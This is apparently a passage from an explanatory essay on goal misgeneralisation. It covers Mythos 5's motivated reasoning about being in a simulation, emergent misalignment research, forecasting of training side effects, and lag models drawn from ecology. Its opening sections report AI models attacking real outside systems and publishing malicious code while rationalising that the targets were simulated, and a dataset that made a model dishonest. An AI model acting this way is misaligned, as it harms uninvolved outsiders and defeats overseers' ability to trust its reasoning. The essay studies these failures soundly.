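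The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated clocks showing 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the model was released that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. All of them favoured simulation, the conclusion that allowed the task to go on, and the researchers observed none that favoured the opposite. A careless but honest reasoner would be expected to make some mistakes in both directions. Errors that always favour one outcome are evidence that the outcome is influencing the reasoning, which is why the researchers call it "motivated reasoning".

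Anthropic had already revised its view of a similar case. In July 2026 it attributed several other incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, to the models' belief that those systems were part of a simulation. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Making it clearer that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, though the model admitted more often that real harm was possible. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding work, were much more likely to read it as signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task that depended on the answer.

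Here the model eventually stopped, once the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. That is hard to reconcile with the AISI replay, in which 16 clarifications were not enough. The exercises differed, and evidence that is unambiguous to a researcher may not be so to a model in the middle of a task. At the least, nobody should conclude from the replay that facts never affect what Mythos 5 does.

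Other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the name matched its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its failure was closer to an honest mistake about permission. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised that it was not and stopped at once. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on attacking, so the run in which it stopped was a poor guide to its disposition.

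As with InstructGPT, outsiders cannot tell whether any of this is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. A natural guess is that everything within reach in practice exercises was a legitimate target, so "get the data" and "get the data without harming outsiders" always earned the same reward. The change to a live network would then separate the two, just as moving the coin separated "go right" from "get the coin". Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. In that case the feedback was partly at fault. Anthropic looked for the cause and found no single one. It saw biased reasoning in some training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts somewhat against the idea that training favoured it.

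In 100 other simulated scenarios, newer models attacked less often. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic suspects that improved training partly explains the decline in biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious, because the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. Two systems with equally few recorded attacks could therefore behave very differently once the practical obstacles were gone.

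Mythos 5 plans, looking for another route when it meets an obstacle, and in that respect it is much closer to Hubinger's picture than the lander is. But its behaviour also divides into cases, much as Barnett proposed. It responds one way when working on a task and another when someone asks for its opinion. Järviniemi and colleagues think its training in good conduct may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, an inspector who interviews the model is examining the wrong case. To learn what it will do on a task, the inspector has to change the evidence during the task and see which changes make it stop.

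## Whether the new goal can be predicted from training

Testing a model in this way tells developers about its goals only after they have built it. They would rather predict its goals from the training data and the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do this for a very capable system. In 2026 several research groups tried it with much weaker systems, both language models and agents in mazes.

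### Goals that earn the same reward

Knowing what the designers wanted isn't enough to predict which goal a policy will learn, because two goals that call for the same actions throughout training earn the same reward. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Another million ordinary CoinRun levels would have been as consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right" as the first 100,000 were. Seeking reward for its own sake is another candidate, and it fits any training set.

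*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. The paper mainly concerns whether developers can train an AI to report honestly on things the developers can't check. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, an agent that aims to say whether the code is correct scores the same as one that aims to say what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

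The general result concerns an intended goal *U* and a rival goal *Ũ*, each written as a score for outcomes. Let *S* be the set of conditions that the developers train in, and σ any one of them. Training is *ambiguous* between the two goals if, in every training condition, exactly the same policies π are best for both:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

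The rival goal *Ũ* *substantially diverges* from the intended goal *U* if, in some condition, every policy that is best for *Ũ* is very poor for *U*. (Friedl and colleagues don't say how poor, so their definition is as vague here as Langosco and colleagues'.) Suppose that training may produce any agent that acts optimally for *U* in the training conditions. Then, if the training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, it may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

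To prove this, imagine an agent that acts optimally for *Ũ* everywhere. In the training conditions, whatever is best for *Ũ* is also best for *U*, so this agent gets a perfect score. Training may produce any agent with a perfect score, including this one. When the agent then meets the condition in which the goals diverge, it does very badly by the designers' standard.

The theorem depends mainly on an assumption about what training may produce. Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". The theorem is therefore partly about the developers' ignorance. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it doesn't apply to developers who know that their kind of network always learns one of the two goals. It also doesn't rule out methods that use other criteria to choose between equally successful agents,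 such as examining their internal workings. The version about honesty rules out only a guarantee from training that depends on behaviour alone.

The theorem also describes perfect agents, and real agents can fail in cases it doesn't cover. The mouse in the cheese maze kept relying on the corner even when its training data were no longer ambiguous, which a perfect agent would not have done. So adding examples that separate two goals doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right one.

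In practice, when several goals fit the training reward, inductive bias determines which one a network acquires. If researchers could measure that bias, and if it stayed the same across training runs, they could predict the goal.

### Preferences in a maze

The strongest evidence that the new goal can be predicted from training comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young in May 2026. They trained agents to find a coloured shape in an eight-by-eight maze. The agents earned one point for reaching the shape and lost a tenth of a point for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

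The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 combinations. One agent trained on each. One copy of each agent then trained for a second stage on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted three million steps.

During training, these agents saw only one object at a time, so an agent that had learned to find red crosses had no reason to weigh colour and shape differently. To find out which mattered more, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair 100 times.

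Brown and Young tested whether each agent had consistent preferences, rather than wandering about or preferring a first object to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. They gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players are rated from their results. The bigger the gap between two objects' scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher-scoring one. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. This test used a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes had contained distractor objects that earned nothing. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly identified the agent's favourite in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

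That is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences, even though nothing in their training required them to. But the scores came from watching the same agent make other choices, so the 89.73% measures how consistent the agents were. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted their preferences from their training.

The preferences depended on the training in a regular way. Some features were more *salient* than others, meaning that agents learned to value them more readily. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black, the least salient feature, was also the colour of the maze walls, which a designer who thought only about the goal object might not have considered.

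Earlier preferences also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after the second stage, even though that stage never rewarded them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value redness more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

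### Calculating an agent's choice

To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young replace the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with an imaginary learner that has ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape. A table called *S* records how salient each feature is and how much learning about one feature affects another. They simulate each stage of an agent's training by adjusting the ten numbers until the learner pursues that stage's goal, then read off how much it values every other object.

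For a learner that starts from zero and trains fully on one goal, with no distractors, the value of a new object is

$$V(\phi')=\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi}{\tau\,\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^{2}}$$

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the features of the training goal, and φ′ is the same kind of list for the new object. The smaller τ is, the more strongly the learner ends up pursuing its goal, and the training goal always ends up with a value of 1/τ.

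Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *S* give every shape a weight of 2 and every colour a weight of 1, with no effect of one feature on another, and let τ be 0.2. Multiplying *S* by its transpose squares the weights, so a shared shape counts for 4 and a shared colour for 1. The learner trains on a red cross. The bottom of the fraction is 0.2 × (4 + 1) = 1. A blue cross shares only the shape and scores 4, whereas a red diamond shares only the colour and scores 1. The proportion of choices that go to the blue cross, among episodes in which the agent reaches either object, is

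$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}}\approx 0.95$$

If we swap the weights, so that colours get 2 and shapes get 1, the red diamond scores 4 and the blue cross scores 1, and the agent picks the red diamond about 95% of the time. The prediction has reversed because of a change in the network's bias alone, with the same designer's purpose, reward and training mazes as before. The observer who failed to foresee sucralose lacked the same kind of information about human appetite.

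The 95% figure depends on a value of τ chosen for convenience. The value that best fits the real agents is about 0.7, which would reduce the preference for the blue cross to about 70% with the same invented weights.

The same arithmetic explains why old values persist. Suppose the learner, with the original weights, trains on a red diamond before it trains on the red cross. After the first stage, red is worth 1 and diamonds are worth 4. The red cross is already worth 1 for its colour, so the second stage only has to add 4 to reach 5. The learner divides this in the usual proportion, with 3.2 going to shape and 0.8 to colour.

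| Feature | Value after training on a red cross only | Value after a red diamond, then a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cross | 4 | 3.2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 4 |

No diamonds appear in the second stage, so nothing in it lowers the value the learner gives to diamonds. If the learner then meets a red cross and a red diamond together, it values the cross at 5 and the diamond at 5.8, so it goes to the diamond about 69% of the time. Its performance in the second stage would not have shown this preference.

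### How well the calculation works

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (the entries of *S*, τ and a starting value) to all 298 agents together. In 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, the fitted model correctly predicted from an agent's training history alone which object the agent would choose more often. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%.

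Both figures come from agents that the researchers had used to fit the model, but the model did nearly as well on training histories they had held back. Its average error was 0.153 on these, compared with 0.151 on the full set and 0.368 for a predictor that treated every outcome as equally likely. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

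A rival model that ignored the order of the training stages scored 87.10%, almost the same, while one that considered only the last stage scored 77.28%. So knowing everything an agent had trained on was important, but knowing the order added little on average. Brown and Young did find clear effects of order when two goals shared a feature. They suggest that these effects account for a small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture them.

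The researchers used the same training algorithm, type of network and kind of maze for every agent, and trained each agent only once, so the biases they measured may not apply elsewhere. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line usually chose by colour rather than shape, the opposite of the general tendency in Brown and Young's mazes. A developer who used the salience table from one maze to predict behaviour in the other could have made confident but wrong predictions.

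The tests also used agents held back from the fitting, but no new kinds of object. No agent had trained on a circle as its goal, but the fitted table has an entry for circles because Brown and Young had watched other agents encounter them. The method can't produce an entry for a feature that no similar agent has met. This limits its use in the case that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a new technology offers an option that never existed before. The results do show that an acquired goal can be predictable in a simple world if someone has already studied many similar systems.

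### Insecure code and old bird names

The results that best support Yudkowsky and Soares come from language models. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a specialised dataset) to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly when asked a wide range of questions unrelated to code. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that Betley's team discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by accident.

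Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested models from four families, fine-tuning one copy of each on insecure code and another on matching secure code, which helps to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extra coding practice. Each model answered the eight open-ended questions from the original study 30 times, and another model scored the answers. Scores fell after the insecure-code training in all four families. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which used new datasets, found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights.

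*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that specialists surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey (the researchers fixed its plan in advance) in which experts failed to predict the result. Such surveys are better evidence than people's memories of being surprised, because most results look less surprising afterwards.

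Emergent misalignment isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralisation, since the rewarded behaviour, writing insecure code, is already harmful. Betley and colleagues used data that look more innocent in a December 2025 paper on "weird generalization", training models to answer requests for a bird species with an outdated name. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, which changed its answers on other subjects too. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and wasn't statistically significant in the small model Qwen3-8B.

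A similar dataset contains only numbers paired with cities. Asked to name a place related to the number 91, for example, the model learns to answer "Danzig". *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that a model trained this way began to bring up German nationalism unprompted and talk about the imperial and Nazi periods, although the data contained no nationalist text. Danzig is the German name for Gdańsk, now a Polish city, so an alert reader of the data might have expected some historical slant, but the unprompted nationalism would have been harder to guess.

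These experiments test how a model generalises from its training data. The researchers retrain the model and then ask it about other subjects, so the results don't show what happens when the world changes around a policy. They still bear on the claim that nobody can foresee an acquired goal, because someone who can't predict how a dataset will affect a model's answers to current questions will probably do no better with future questions.

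### Why the broad lesson wins

As in the maze, the data fit more than one rule. "Write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be harmful" both produce the answers in the insecure-code dataset. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can learn the narrow rule if training includes a suitable penalty. Without the penalty, models tend to learn the broad one. The broad rule fitted the training data more closely, withstood small changes to the model better, and had more influence on how the model handled text like its pretraining data. These measurable properties partly explain the inductive bias, but the researchers measured them after they knew which rule the models preferred.

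Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable before the harmful training begins. They ran an ordinary model on the harmful dataset and on 822 questions from real users, recorded its internal activity, and measured how far the activity for each question was from the average for the dataset. After the harmful training, questions closer to that average tended to get worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and a 0–100 score for how evil the answer was was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

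The correlation is impressive, but developers can use it only to rank questions by how badly a model will answer them after training on a dataset that already contains harmful answers. They can't use it to tell whether an innocent-looking dataset will cause trouble. Li and colleagues also reported the correlation for whichever layer gave the best result, though they found the pattern in many other layers.

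Some of their other results make prediction look more difficult. When they rewrote datasets in a different format but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Someone who read such data only for its meaning would miss features that strongly affect what a model learns.

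Researchers also disagree about whether there is one thing to predict. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful datasets develop the same internal representation of misalignment, so a single detector might work for all of them. Li and colleagues found a shared representation only among datasets with similar formats. In one model, the representations produced by bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Those produced by medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, which means they were practically unrelated. Removing the insecure-code representation from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse. This seems to be a serious problem for a universal detector, although both teams agree that similar datasets produce similar representations.

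Even the size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that reported rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. The usual tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment, an old problem in telling incompetence from a wrong goal. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Forecasting the overall rate would therefore be little help in predicting what a model will do.

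### Forecasts made before training

Two studies from late 2026 directly measured how well people and AI systems can predict the effects of training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,575 datasets that cause unexpected behaviour outside their subject. They showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets of varying difficulty. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets.

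The human result of 63% is poor, but Ye and colleagues had looked for datasets with side effects that are hard to guess, so it doesn't show how well people would do with ordinary training data. Ordinary data can surprise developers too. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. It looked unrelated to honesty but made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after the model's release.

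In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set forecasters a different task, with more than 5,000 questions. Each names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as flattery or deception, and asks whether training on the data would clearly increase that failure. To get the answers, they trained 17 models on 32 datasets and gave them multiple-choice tests for 16 types of failure. They reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to predict how unfamiliar data would affect models more capable than any they had learned from.

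Forecasters were scored mainly on how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.801. An AI auditor first searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers:

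- how often this type of failure had increased in earlier training runs
- how consistently the data push towards this failure
- how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already fails in this way before training

On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the system was right 69.7% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but a developer who relied on it would still be wrong about three times in ten.

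The formula depends almost entirely on the strength of the push towards misbehaviour of any kind. In effect, the system has learned that data encouraging misbehaviour in general cause many failures at once, as experiments on emergent misalignment had found. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to an ordinary language model, its ranking score rose to 0.785. Its earlier score was apparently lower more from a lack of information about how training usually turns out than from an inability to reason about it.

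The 86% in one study and the near-chance scores in the other come from different questions. Ye and colleagues asked forecasters to pick out a behaviour that a dataset would cause, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether a given model would change by a significant amount. The direction of a change is probably easier to predict than its size. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), for example, correctly predicted that a certain behaviour would become more common after training, but it predicted a rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

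These forecasts cover fine-tuning on example answers, with only 1,000 examples in each dataset. Chen and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which is where most of the evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from. Their system also benefits from hindsight, much as Brown and Young's does, because it learned from hundreds of earlier training runs and answers questions about types of failure that somebody had already named. Before the experiment with bird names, nobody would have thought to ask it about a nineteenth-century persona. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing this by hiding some types of failure from the system while it learns. Such a forecast could warn developers of a problem with their data, but they would still have to find out what the model had learned to pursue.

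## What happens when change outruns updating

Even developers who know what a model has learned to pursue may not be able to correct it in time. How far a policy falls behind depends on how fast conditions change, how often developers update it, and how much of the error each update removes.

### The size of the gap

Suppose a single number describes the best policy, such as the ideal setting of a thruster, and this number rises by *v* at every step. Every *T* steps, an update closes a fraction α of the gap between the policy and the current best value. Let *L* be the gap just before an update. The update leaves (1 − α)*L*, and the next *T* steps add *vT*. Once the process has settled, this brings the gap back to *L*:

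$$L=(1-\alpha)L+vT\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L=\frac{vT}{\alpha}$$

With *v* = 1, *T* = 10 and α = 0.5, the gap settles at 20 just before each update and 10 just after. If a policy starts with no gap, its gap is 10 before the first update, 15 before the second and 17.5 before the third, so early measurements would understate the eventual lag.

Updating twice as often halves the gap. Even if each update corrects the whole error (α = 1), the gap grows back to 10 before the next one. Old data widen the gap, because each update then moves the policy towards what used to be best. If the data are *D* steps old, the gap increases by *vD*, so a delay of four steps raises it to 24 before each update and 14 after.

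### The same formula in genetics

Geneticists use the same formula for populations in a steadily changing environment. In the *moving-optimum model*, which Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, review at length, natural selection favours some best value of a trait such as body size, and that value moves by *k* each generation. Selection closes a fraction *s* of the gap between the population's average and the best value:

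$$s=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+V_s}$$

Here σ²<sub>g</sub> is the trait's genetic variance, and *V<sub>s</sub>* is larger when selection is weaker. The gap settles at *k*/*s*, which equals *vT*/α when updates are one generation apart. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019) uses the same ratio to calculate the largest gap at which a population can still replace itself.

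Suppose the trait has a standard deviation of 1, a genetic variance of 0.5 and a *V<sub>s</sub>* of 20. Each generation then closes about 2.4% of the gap between the population's average and the best value. If the best value moves by 0.03 per generation, the average ends up about 1.2 standard deviations behind.

The formula gives a finite gap at any speed of change, but real populations can fail altogether. In the moving-optimum model, the loss of fitness grows roughly with the square of the speed of change. Above a critical speed, the population shrinks, loses genetic variation and adapts even more slowly.

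Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 119,984 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Only 5.1% survived 240,000 generations of steady change, and the median population died out after 141 generations. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain a change of at most 2–4% of a trait's standard deviation per generation. They also warn that a population can change steadily, and so appear to keep up, while falling further behind. Likewise, improvement with every retraining doesn't show that a model is keeping up, because the best policy may have moved further in the meantime.

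### Limits on any learner

More frequent updates can't remove the gap completely, because a learner also needs time to find out what has changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied a gambler who repeatedly chooses among *K* slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. The machines' average payouts can drift or jump. Adding up the largest change in any machine's average from each round to the next gives the total variation, *V*. The gambler's *regret* is the expected shortfall compared with someone who always knows which machine is best. Over *n* rounds, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least

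$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}$$

where *C* is a positive constant. If payouts keep changing at a steady rate, *V* grows in proportion to *n*, and so does this minimum. The average loss per round therefore never falls to zero, even though the gambler can revise the strategy after every round.

To prove this, Besbes and colleagues divide the rounds into batches and make one randomly chosen machine slightly better than the others in each batch. If the advantage is small enough, the gambler can't reliably identify that machine before the next batch begins, when what the gambler has learned becomes useless. Old observations reduce the effect of chance but may be out of date, and a gambler who discards them has too few left to identify the better machine reliably.

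In the bandit result, the minimum loss per round depends on the cube root of the rate of change, so halving the rate lowers the loss by only about a fifth. Halving the rate in the lag formula halves the gap, but this is more optimistic because the formula assumes that every update moves the policy in the right direction. The bandit result is for the worst possible pattern of change, which makes it more pessimistic, since real change is often partly predictable.

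A policy can miss changes in options it has stopped choosing. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that even when payouts vary little by chance, a learner must keep checking options that may have improved since it last tried them. A deployed system produces no new data about an option it has stopped choosing, so retraining on the system's own records won't reveal any later improvement.

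Computation can also be a bottleneck. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) proves that after a tiny change to the likely results of one existing action in one situation, recalculating how much reward the best policy can expect takes, in the worst case, almost as much work as starting again. The proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture in computer science. Updating the calculation for a new action is much easier.

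### What the gap leaves out

The lag formula gives the size of the mismatch but doesn't show which proxy the policy follows. For example, a drone must land on water and has two spots to choose from, only one of which is water. In training, glint correctly indicates the water 95% of the time and damp air does so 85% of the time. A landing on water earns one point, and any other landing loses one. Then solar farms spread across the region, and glint correctly indicates the water only 20% of the time.

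| What the drone follows | Average points before | Average points after |
|---|---|---|
| Glint | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Damp air | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Neither (random choice) | 0 | 0 |

Training favours drones that follow glint, but after the change such a drone does worse than one that chooses at random. A drone that had learned to follow damp air would do as well as before. The world changes at the same speed for both drones, and their operators can retrain them equally often, so neither *v* nor *T* explains the difference.

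Retraining may not close the gap gradually either. Suppose the operators retrain the drone on all past cases, and training picks whichever cue scores better on average. If a share *q* of the cases comes from after the change, glint averages 0.9 − 1.5*q*, which stays above the other cue's 0.7 until *q* exceeds about 13%. With 9,000 old cases, the operators need nearly 1,400 new ones before retraining changes the drone's choice at all, and the drone then switches entirely to the other cue.

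Policies that look the same before a change can also differ because different mechanisms produce their behaviour. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, illustrate this with the hawk-dove game, a simple model of animals competing for a resource. Hawks fight over it, whereas doves share it with other doves and leave it to hawks. With a resource worth 1 and a fight that costs the loser 2, the stable outcome is that animals play hawk half the time and average 0.25. Now suppose the resource's value falls to 0.5:

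- If half the animals are born hawks and half doves, the hawks average −0.125 and the doves 0.125.
- If every animal chooses at random, they all average 0.
- If every animal adjusts its aggression to the resource's value, they play hawk a quarter of the time and average 0.1875.

Someone who had only recorded how often the animals fought before the change could not have predicted which of these would happen.

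### How a good cue becomes a trap

*Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) models an animal that uses a cue, such as the date when spring reaches a certain temperature, to decide when to breed. Its loss grows with the square of its timing error. An animal that makes the best use of the cue loses *K*σ²(1 − ρ²) on average, where ρ is the correlation between the cue and the best breeding time, σ² is the year-to-year variance of the best time, and *K* is a constant.

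Suppose the climate then shifts the average best time by *a* of its standard deviations and the average cue by *c* of its own. An animal that keeps its old rule has an additional loss of

$$K\sigma^2(a-\rho c)^2$$

In the table below, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, so the cue has moved further than the best time. Losses are in units of *K*σ².

| Correlation ρ | Loss before the change | Added loss | Loss after the change |
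|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The added loss is largest with the most reliable cue, because the animal responds to it most strongly and now overreacts. This animal still does better than one with the weakest cue. With the moderate cue, the old response happens to match the new conditions exactly. The same shift in climate can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how strongly the animal had learned to rely on the cue.

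The cue's reliability may also change. McNamara and colleagues find that an animal still following its old rule does better if the correlation rises and worse if it falls. Their model implies that if the averages stay the same but the correlation drops below half its old value, the animal would do better to ignore the cue and always breed on the average date, even if the cue still carries some correct information.

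### Evidence from animals

An *evolutionary trap* occurs when, after rapid environmental change, a cue that once led organisms to good choices leads them to bad ones. Such a history is easy to invent for almost any harmful trait, so *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a well-supported claim needs. Researchers should identify the population and the trait, and ideally show that the trait is inherited. They should also show how the trait affected survival and reproduction in the old environment, what harm it does in the new one, and by what mechanism.

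One case that meets this standard closely resembles the drone. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and solar panels reflect polarised light too. Lloyd and colleagues describe experiments in which insects preferred the panels to water and even laid eggs on them. When the researchers added white borders that did not polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The borders solved the practical problem and were also good evidence that polarised light had attracted the insects.

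In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) describe a trap that developed in the laboratory. They kept 12 populations of spider mites for ten generations. In each generation, they put 100 females from each population where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf, waited 24 hours, and bred only from the mites on one of the plants. In four populations they always chose the mites on tomato, in another four they always chose those on cucumber, and in the rest they alternated between the plants. All the mites lived on tomato between tests.

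The mites preferred cucumber throughout, even in populations where only those that chose tomato could breed. They reproduced about equally well on both plants at the start, but better on tomato by the end. In the lag formula, α was close to zero for the preference. Mortier and Bonte suggest that inherited preferences varied too little among the mites for selection to change them. Frequent updates with strong feedback don't help if the learner never produces the alternative that the feedback would reward.

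Mortier and Bonte measured preference and reproduction before and after, but they only infer that cucumber had once been the better choice. Their evidence about the old environment is therefore the weak point by Lloyd and colleagues' standard.

*Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (Riedy, Wassink and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible trap in lake sturgeon. These fish spawn in spring in response to warming water and the new moon. In cold water, the young take about 30 days, roughly one lunar cycle, to reach the stage at which they drift downstream. They therefore drift on dark nights, alongside many other small animals that distract predators. Warmer water speeds up their development, so they may drift in moonlight, and it also makes them smaller.

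The researchers raised eight families of sturgeon at 10°C and 18°C, then released the larvae into an artificial stream with two predatory fish for an hour. They varied the light and the number of other prey across 64 trials. Their fitted model implies these survival rates when other prey were plentiful:

| Light | Raised at 10°C | Raised at 18°C |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 69% | 58% |
| Moonlit | 43% | 19% |

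Warm rearing lowered larval survival by 11 percentage points in the dark and 24 in moonlight, so part of the harm came from the combination of warmth and moonlight. But larvae raised in warm water and released with few other prey, as is typical late in the season, had survival rates of only 6% in moonlight and 19% in the dark. The results therefore suggest that early spawning could lose its advantage, but not that it would become worse than late spawning. The experiment measured the survival of the young and did not test whether adults can change when they spawn.

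Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic change, as Pope emphasised, but it can still be too slow. In *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, Kloskowski (2021) followed red-necked grebes nesting on Polish fish ponds. Ponds stocked with tiny fish provided plenty of food for chicks, while those stocked with larger fish attracted adults in spring but left the chicks hungry. Farmers often changed the stock from year to year.

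After a year on a poor pond, grebes moved in 33 of 40 cases, usually to a pond that had been good the year before. The new pond turned out to be poor in 26 of those moves. About half of all the ponds were good in a typical year, so choosing at random would probably have worked better. The lag formula assumes that the world keeps moving in one direction, so that even late updates help. If conditions alternate, a learner that always adjusts to last year's conditions may keep choosing wrongly.

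### Retraining and adapting in context

For an AI system, the interval *T* is the time between retrained versions. Downes (2026) notes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that language models are normally trained and then frozen. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, trained on data that end two months before release. Even if each update corrected every error those data revealed, each version would be two months out of date at release and five months out of date when it was replaced.

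Researchers are trying to remove the delay between a change in the world and an update to the policy. Downes describes a research model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that adjusts its own weights. Fan's team tested it by having it repair a damaged version of itself, which is a different task from keeping up with a changing world. Narrower products have moved towards frequent updating. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software has added a continual-learning feature to its industrial software to help it adapt to changing production environments.

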